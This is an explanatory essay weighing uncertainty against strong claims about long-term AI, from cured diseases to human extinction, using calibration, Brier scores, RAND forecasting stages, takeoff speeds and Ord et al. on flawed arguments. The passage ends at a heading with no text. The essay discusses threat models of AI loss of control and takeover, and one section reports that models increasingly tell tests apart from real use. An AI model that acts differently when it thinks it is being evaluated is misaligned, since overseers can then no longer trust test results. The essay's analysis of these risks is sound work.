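# How much should uncertainty count against strong claims about long-term AI?

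## What counts as a strong claim about AI, and what it means to be uncertain

Predictions about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) range from the end of most disease to human extinction. Researchers and company heads make these predictions confidently, and many say in the same essay or interview that nobody can know the future. Anyone who has to act on one of these predictions, such as a voter, a donor or a student choosing a career, then has to decide how much that uncertainty should count against it.

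A strong claim is a confident statement that AI will or will not have an extreme effect, good or bad. Confident denials count because a person who rules out catastrophe also claims to know how a long and unfamiliar development will end.

### Examples of strong claims

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". Those 5-10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to design and direct experiments as well as analyse their results. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talent would speed up these discoveries at least tenfold. For example, biologists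 knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. Amodei also wrote, of the whole essay, "Everything I'm saying could very easily be wrong".

The catastrophic counterpart comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than any person, with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. The claim gives no date and applies only if someone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding close to today's. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent that, so being nearly certain of the claim does not commit them to being nearly certain that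 humanity will die.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind present AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he does not worry "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. *Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction* (Park Ji-eun, 2026), a Korean news report, gives one of his reasons: AI advances gradually and in many fields, so a sudden, all-powerful system that rules humanity cannot appear. That "cannot" is as strong as the "will" in Yudkowsky and Soares. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes a more modest denial. He rejects extinction by 2030 but expects that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. Marcus's claim can be tested within a few years because it names a date,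 which LeCun's does not.

Small changes of wording make a large difference to how much a speaker has claimed, so a listener should settle which sentence they are judging before asking how likely it is. Anthropic's prospectus for its sale of shares said that AI could help cure major diseases and could also evolve beyond human understanding and control, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Almost any future is compatible with both statements. Amodei went further in an August 2026 post, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, which said it "will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". By November, he was saying in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in, probably, less than a decade, as Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics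 of the past* reports. This is a stronger claim, because a disease is curable once somebody finds a treatment but becomes a relic only when nearly every patient gets one. Neither of these two sentences includes the essay's condition that powerful AI must come first. Amodei has also conceded, in a July 2026 interview reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year.

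### What a speaker may mean by "very uncertain"

Sometimes the speaker means by "uncertain" that many different outcomes are possible. Amodei's guess about biology covers a wide range. The central figure is 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period and very sceptical of a hundred years in one. (A thousand years in ten is the same average pace as a hundred in one, but experiments take a minimum time and scientists must repeat them, which limits progress most over a short period.) When the range is wide, the listener should ask how much of it the claim covers.

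In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Someone could fill one book with stories of how this came about and another with stories of how it did not, but it would still be a mistake to settle on a middling probability. The less anyone knows about the future of whales, the less probability they should give to such a specific outcome. A broad claim, however, can be nearly certain even when the details are very uncertain. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another supplement, they point out that a person who plays the chess program Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win.

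The chess example proves that the combination is possible, but it is weaker evidence that superintelligence is a case of it. People trust Stockfish to win because chess programs have a long record against humans and the rules define winning, and superintelligence has no such record. Even if a superintelligence would reach its goal, a further argument is needed to show that the goal leaves no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods give developers little control over which goals an AI pursues, and that most goals would be bad for humans, so a good future is the narrow outcome. Marcus objects that a machine with both the motive and the intelligence would still need some way to annihilate the entire species, and he has never seen the people who fear this explain it with any sophistication. Both sides can accept the rule about narrow outcomes, but they disagree about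 which outcome is narrow.

A speaker may instead have a single statement in mind and little confidence that it is true. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post, which Marcus reproduces, that AI could kill all humans and that the chance of this within a decade was above 10%. That is low confidence in the ordinary sense, since the figure is consistent with thinking survival much more likely, but it is still alarming. "I'm not sure" could describe Hubinger's estimate or one of 55% equally well, so a listener learns more by asking for the figure and then the reasons behind it. Lowering the figure merely because the speaker sounds unsure would be a mistake here, because it already includes the doubt.

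The hardest case is a speaker who has no model to reason from, or who doubts that their model contains the right things. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls this uncertainty about the frame. The frame is the list of variables and categories that an analyst chose before calculating anything, and whatever the analyst left off the list has no effect on the error bars. Fauriat writes that before 2008, banks' risk models never produced a scenario in which mortgages failed together across many regions. An older example is a turkey that grows more confident each morning that it will be fed, and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday.

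More calculation within the same frame would not have helped the turkey. Fauriat recommends looking outside the frame, for example by inviting hostile reviewers or by imagining that the forecast has already failed and asking why. The same methods can be used on all the claims above, including both LeCun's premise of gradual progress and Amodei's account of what limits biology. But the argument applies to every forecast, even tomorrow's weather, and it includes no estimate of how often frames fail. A listener cannot use it alone to decide which AI claims to discount, or by how much.

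### Probabilities and how to score them

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Fauriat gives the example of a sailor who puts the chance of needing a satellite phone on a crossing at 20%. The sailor will either need the phone or not, and the 20% describes the sailor's judgment rather than the crossing itself.

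We can still check such numbers if there are enough of them. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If a person is well calibrated, things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

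Brier's main concern was that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system instead of stating what they believed. His answer is now called the Brier score. For one forecast of a yes-or-no event, in the form most people use today, it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

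| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 90% forecast that fails scores 0.81, more than three times the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores either way. Even so, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone's real belief is q and the number they state is p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. For someone who believes 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster who knows enough to say 70% should therefore expect a worse score from saying 50%, though not as bad as from saying 100%.

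The score on a single forecast reveals very little about a forecaster's calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten of their 90% forecasts. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, so evidence about the forecaster's calibration has to come from other questions.

Brier recommended that a forecaster with no special skill start from the local climate record. Across ten forecasts in the same paper, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19, and the gap measures their skill. The 30% comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a rate. Even for rain, the rate depends on whether the class is all days, January days or January days with a west wind. For advanced AI,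 people disagree about whether any past cases are similar enough to use.

### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from chance in the world, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or from a lack of knowledge about the world, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a machine-learning paper, gives the usual test for telling them apart, which is that more observations of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

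However, the line between chance and ignorance depends on what the observer's model includes. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Conversely, uncertainty that comes from ignorance can be as hard to reduce as chance. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies any error about the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by some 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one as wide as a disk. The ball obeys fixed laws throughout, but no measurement could be fine enough to predict the thirteenth bounce.

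Some ignorance can also be reduced only by the right kind of evidence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden fair coin decides the outcome, and none of the data from the setting where the prediction matters depends on the coin. After a million observations from that setting, the forecaster still knows nothing about the outcome, but observing the coin once by another route would settle it. The theorem doesn't show that AI is such a case, but the resemblance is worrying. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the outcome depends on what a superintelligence built with present methods would pursue. Watching weaker systems behave well for another year might reveal little about that, while some other kind of evidence, perhaps from a system's internal workings, might reveal a lot.

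Researchers disagree about how to measure ignorance, and a single percentage can hide the difference. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents built on language models, describes a belief that counts as maximally ignorant under one definition and close to minimally ignorant under another. For example, two engineers might both put the chance that a new machine fails on its first run at 50%. The first is sure that it either always fails or never does, but can't say which. The second thinks every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The first engineer is more ignorant if ignorance means how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but the second is more ignorant if it means how many possibilities remain. If the machine fails once, the first engineer's estimate that it will fail again rises to 100%, while the second's rises only to two-thirds. Someone who says "fifty-fifty"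 about AI could resemble either engineer, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much another year of research might change their mind.

### The question for the listener

When a speaker admits being uncertain about a strong claim, should the listener assign it a lower probability, consider a wider range of outcomes, give it less weight in decisions, or do none of these?

People often treat these responses as the same, but they can differ. Suppose a reader of Amodei's essay thinks its prediction of fifty to a hundred years of progress is 60% likely. The reader could lower that probability to 30%. They could also widen the range to between ten and a thousand years, and be more confident that the truth lies in the wider range. Or they could keep the 60% but give the claim less weight in decisions, for example by refusing to cancel a pension because of it. They would be right to change nothing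 if the 60% already allowed for everything the speaker has just admitted. A lower probability also doesn't always change the decision. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a fifty-fifty guess about whether superintelligence would kill everyone is more than enough to justify an aggressive international response.

To decide how to respond to a particular claim, the listener first breaks it into what AI systems could do, where people would use them, and whether people could keep control of them. The listener then considers which way uncertainty moves the estimate and examines the argument itself, which may have many steps that all have to hold. Next, the listener can compare the result with the judgments of experts and of people with a proven record in forecasting, and look at how earlier predictions about AI turned out. The listener can express the answer as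 a single probability, a range, plain words, or a pair of figures called Belief (the share of evidence that supports the claim) and Plausibility (the share that does not count against it). Finally, the listener decides what to do, which for some people includes whether to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

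## Separating a claim into capabilities, deployment and control

The claim that AI will eliminate cancer contains at least three predictions: someone will build systems that can find the cures, health services will adopt what the systems find, and the systems will keep doing what people want as their influence grows. The claim that AI will kill everyone also requires equally powerful systems, and usually their wide use, but it includes the prediction that they will not keep doing what people want. Anyone who doubts a premise the two claims share must therefore have less confidence in both.

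*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, divides forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a similar way. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and distinguishes three stages. In the capability stage, a system with this ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when organisations build the ability into products and routines that many people use. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

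A transformation can be good or bad, so the listener also has to ask about control, or whether people can keep the systems doing what people want. That depends partly on how much authority people hand over. A hospital might let an AI system suggest a prescription for a doctor to sign, or let it prescribe on its own. Both are deployment, but only the second allows a mistake to reach the patient before anyone has looked at it.

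### How the definition moves the date

In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. The previous year's survey had given 2060 and 2164. The first date therefore moved 13 years earlier between surveys and the second 48 years earlier, while the two questions in the 2023 survey produced dates 69 years apart.

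Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, because they take full automation to require economic use as well as ability. However, respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Much of the gap therefore looks like an effect of wording, and Sarma and colleagues also list it among the survey's framing effects. Whatever the cause, people can cite the same survey to report that experts expect human-level AI in the 2040s or in the next century.

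Forecast dates also vary with the definition used. In early 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was about 2033, but its questions require less of an AI than many definitions of AGI do. Some forecasters compare AI with a typical worker, and others with the best human professional in each field. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects instead of its abilities, and means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A listener should find out which definition a forecast uses before relying on its date.

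### What AI systems will be able to do

Better definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues trace the rest of it to three questions, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff. The capability question is whether current methods, with more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI.

People who think so rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's error and the computing power and data used to train it. These relationships have held while computing power grew by several orders of magnitude. The length of the tasks that AI can do has also grown steadily. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates each software task by how long a human professional needs for it, then finds the length at which AI agents succeed half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late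 2025, reached nearly five hours, which was above the trend.

Skeptics reply that a falling error rate is not the same as general intelligence. LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Developers may also use up the stock of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how well machine-written text can replace it. Some of the skeptics' best-known evidence is already old, such as tests from 2024 in which models reasoned inconsistently over several steps. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores will not resolve the disagreement. Success on tasks quite unlike anything in the training data would be stronger evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue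 at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

For long-term claims, much of this is a dispute about timing. Even LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. Someone who agrees with him has reason to doubt that most diseases will be curable by the mid-2030s, but far less reason to doubt a prediction that gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to techniques like today's, so if superintelligence needs a new approach, as LeCun thinks, their claim may not apply to whatever people eventually build.

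### How widely people will use AI, and with what authority

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and think each has its own speed limit. They also treat highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. A company may start drafting its emails with a chatbot within a week but wait many years before letting one run a chemical plant.

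Electricity is the usual precedent for slow deployment. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods to benefit from it. Regulation, legal liability and public opposition could similarly slow AI's deployment. Robots and factories also take time to build, however capable the software is.

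The evidence so far is consistent with both strong and sceptical claims about AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Effects on output were harder to find. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. Danish data up to early 2024 showed almost no effect on the labour market as a whole. This is what we would expect if AI matters little, but also if its effects are slow to appear, as electricity's were.

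Sarma and colleagues report the more basic objection that past technologies may be the wrong reference class. An electric motor could not help anyone redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might learn on the job, adapt to the organisation that uses it and solve some of the problems that delay its own adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the inference, but some barriers would remain, since a hospital regulator who wants five years of safety data would still have to wait five years for it.

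Narayanan and Kapoor present slow diffusion as their median outcome but don't say how probable it is. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a technology can be normal in their sense and still change almost everything. If they are right, Amodei's suggestion that major diseases will be relics within a decade is unlikely to come true, because it depends on fast adoption. Their argument does little to weaken a prediction that AI will *eventually* end most disease.

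*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is more doubtful about predicting which effects AI will have. It points out that AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected soon, did not materialise. Nobody can predict such effects from a technology's capabilities alone, because they depend on how people respond to it. This is a reason for caution about any detailed picture of life with advanced AI, pleasant or unpleasant.

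### Whether people can keep control

The takeoff question is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. The speed matters for control because it determines how much time people would have to notice and correct a problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes or days.

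Those who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and that each improvement would reach users and have visible effects before the next one arrived. Others argue that once AI systems do most of the research, each generation will help build a better one, and years of progress could shrink to months or weeks. This could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders saw anything. A third view is that shortages of hardware or data and diminishing returns to research would slow improvement, so that a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence.

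Evidence on takeoff is thin. In tests from 2024, AI agents beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, but the humans did better when both had more time. The leading laboratories hold the most useful records, which cover how much of their own research they have automated. Sarma and colleagues note that even a sharp rise in automation would be ambiguous, because the extra help might only sustain the present pace of progress.

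Control also depends on more than having time to react. People could fail to correct a problem that developed slowly, and a fast takeoff could go well if the systems had the right aims from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with controlling AI making up a growing share of human work, and they don't think this requires any technical breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects that last point as deeply wrong. The review by Bengio and colleagues finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This should worry optimists, because it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that control will hold afterwards.

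In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) challenges an assumption behind much of the fear about control, that AI will be a single agent pursuing its own goal across the whole world. He observes that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as a mind inside a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He starts instead from how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. In his account, agents are "a class of service-providing products", a phrase quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, and AI progress does not depend on them.

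In drug development, for example, one service could propose molecules, another could predict which are toxic, and a third could plan the trials. Each would have a limited task and would pass its result to a person or to the next service. Together they might far outperform any human team, although none would have a goal beyond its task. If advanced AI takes this form, someone can give a very high estimate of its capability and still give a low estimate of the risk of losing control. Many catastrophic arguments take for granted a link between the two, which this model removes without making the cures any less likely.

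AI may not take this form. A person who wants a system to earn money with as little supervision as possible is asking for an open-ended agent, and companies have a strong incentive to sell one. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a blogger who discussed the model with Drexler several times, calls the ideas important but remains sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler's argument gives much stronger support to the claim that very capable AI *need not* be a single agent than to the claim that people will choose to do without such agents. Limited services can also do great harm if someone uses them maliciously.

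### What forecasters disagree about

When two people disagree about the effects of AI, they may have different expectations of the technology, or they may expect the same technology to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's economic impact differ mainly because forecasters have different expectations of the technology. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by surveying 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public.

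Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human, but the scenarios didn't specify whether anyone would use it. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming each scenario occurred. Economists on average gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

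| Group | People in the study | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median was close to the 30% yearly growth that some writers on AI have discussed. Economists who expected modest effects most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, along with ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, describes the reasoning of the fifth of respondents who forecast the most growth by 2030. Some of them expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles. Others thought the world might change so much that American GDP would no longer be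 a relevant measure.

Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find out where the differences came from. Variance measures how spread out a set of values is. For the economists, they combined everyone's range of possible growth rates for 2030 into one distribution, then divided its variance into four parts.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 | Share of variance |
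|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

About 84% of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. The other 16.4% comes from disagreement between them, nearly all of it about the effects of AI for a given level of progress. On this evidence, Cunningham was wrong about economists. The pattern is similar for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about progress for 0.2%.

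Economists disagree widely about AI progress, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Their disagreement contributes little because, on average, they expect the scenario to make little difference to growth. In this method, the contribution equals the variance in people's probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap in expected growth between rapid progress and the alternative. That gap was only about one percentage point, and a gap of ten points would have made the contribution a hundred times as large. Many people think the gap is enormous for extinction, so the 0.3% should not be carried over to arguments about it.

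The method also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress. So if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, part of their difference counts as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could also read "rapid" and imagine different abilities, though the written explanations suggest that most imagined something similar. The sample is another limit, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. Still, it would take a lot of misclassification to reverse a gap as wide as 16.1% against 0.3%. Someone judging a claim about growth or jobs should spend less time on how good AI will get and more on why the speaker expects the economy to respond as they describe.

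### A worked example

Splitting a claim also makes it possible to see what each doubt does to the total. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.5 that AI will become capable enough to transform the world. If it does, they think the chance that people deploy it widely and with real authority is 0.6. If both happen, they put the chance that people lose control, with catastrophic results, at 0.2. Then

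catastrophe = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06

For utopia the first two steps are the same. Control then has to hold, which has a probability of 0.8, and people have to share the gains widely, which the listener puts at 0.5:

utopia = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12

Each number after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 0.6 is the chance of wide deployment if the capability exists. Lowering it because the capability may never arrive would be a mistake, since the 0.5 already accounts for that possibility.

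| | Original numbers | Capability raised to 0.9 | Control failure raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.06 | 0.108 | 0.12 |
| Utopia | 0.12 | 0.216 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.82 | 0.676 | 0.79 |

Raising the probability of powerful AI from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probabilities of utopia and catastrophe by the same proportion, so utopia remains twice as likely. Lowering it would shrink both. Someone who dismisses extinction because AI will never be that powerful therefore can't also expect the same AI to cure nearly everything. Doubt about control instead shifts probability from utopia to catastrophe. When the chance that control fails rises from 0.2 to 0.4, catastrophe becomes twice as likely and the probability of utopia falls by a quarter. Utopia loses less than catastrophe gains because some of the added probability of catastrophe comes from cases where control would have held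 but a few people would have kept the benefits.

The example is simpler than any real claim. It treats every loss of control as a catastrophe and leaves out catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The numbers may also depend on one another. More capable systems may be harder to control, and if so, raising the first number should also change the third. Adding steps to account for these problems introduces new errors.

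However, the calculation understates the chance of catastrophe by assuming that it requires wide deployment. In a rapid takeoff, people could lose control of a system that had never left the laboratory. If the listener gives this a 0.05 chance in worlds where the capability exists without wide deployment, the total probability of catastrophe rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01, to 0.07. Utopia still requires wide deployment, because a cure that stays in the laboratory doesn't help any patients. Slow diffusion is therefore a somewhat stronger reason to doubt the utopian claim than the catastrophic one.

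## Working out which way uncertainty moves the estimate

Every number in a calculation like that one rests on an argument that may be wrong. To allow for this, a listener has to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how likely the claim would be if it were. People who point out that the future is uncertain usually have only the first judgment in mind, but the second determines whether doubt should make the listener more or less worried.

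### A formula for doubting an argument

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied a standard rule of probability to disasters that scientists had judged extremely unlikely. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance assuming the report's argument is sound. The report cannot fully account for mistakes in its own argument, because that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong.

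The argument is either sound or unsound, and the claim may come true either way, so its probability has two parts:

P(claim) = P(claim | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(claim | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second part is rarely zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. To fill it in, a listener can start from their baseline estimate, the probability they would give the claim if they set the argument aside. (The two can differ if the mistake would itself be good or bad news, which matters later.)

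In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

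The formula works equally well for claims about AI. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Probability if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Baseline estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction, middling baseline | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.892 |
| Confident prediction, low baseline | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.794 |
| Confident denial, low baseline | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.000011 |

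With the middling baseline of 0.5, the sum is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.892. With the low baseline of 0.01, it is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794. The denial rises from one in a million to about eleven in a million, although its author is 99.9% sure of the argument. That probability is still tiny, but the increase could matter when the outcome is human extinction.

Rearranging the formula shows how far the estimate moves:

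change = P(unsound) × (baseline estimate − P(claim | argument sound))

Doubt moves an estimate towards the baseline. It lowers the estimate of someone who confidently predicts an outcome and raises the estimate of someone who confidently denies it. The change is larger when the argument is more likely to be wrong or the baseline is further from the estimate. Two people can agree that an argument has a one-in-five chance of being wrong and still reach different conclusions because their baselines differ.

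Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimated probability of a disaster. They agree that it could in general, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers an estimate that is close to certainty.

### How often arguments fail

An argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, because its model leaves something out, or because someone makes a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the effect of lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial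 units and another expected metric ones.

Given this record, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw looks optimistic. Cokol and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. García-Berthou and Alcaraz checked a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors, mostly in rounding and transcription, in about 11% of the statistical results.

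The main test case comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues calculated in 1999 that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their reasoning had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

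The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that nobody could have observed anything else. If such collisions usually destroyed planets, the only observers left would be on planets that had escaped, and they would have much the same evidence as we do. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the collider was at least as safe as its defenders had thought.

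*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider were below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes from the collider would evaporate. If the black holes did not evaporate, they also could not lose their electric charge, and natural black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A critic has to defeat all of these arguments. Several arguments about AI provide much less protection if they all assume, for example, that advanced AI will be a single agent with its own goal.

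Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid people to do anything at all. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible way for it to cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

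They admit that the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest number to estimate, and that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be. For AI, the chance of a flaw is also unknown. The physicists were using well-tested theories, while arguments about superintelligence have no comparable support, so the 0.8 in the table may well be too generous.

### The argument that uncertainty should reassure people

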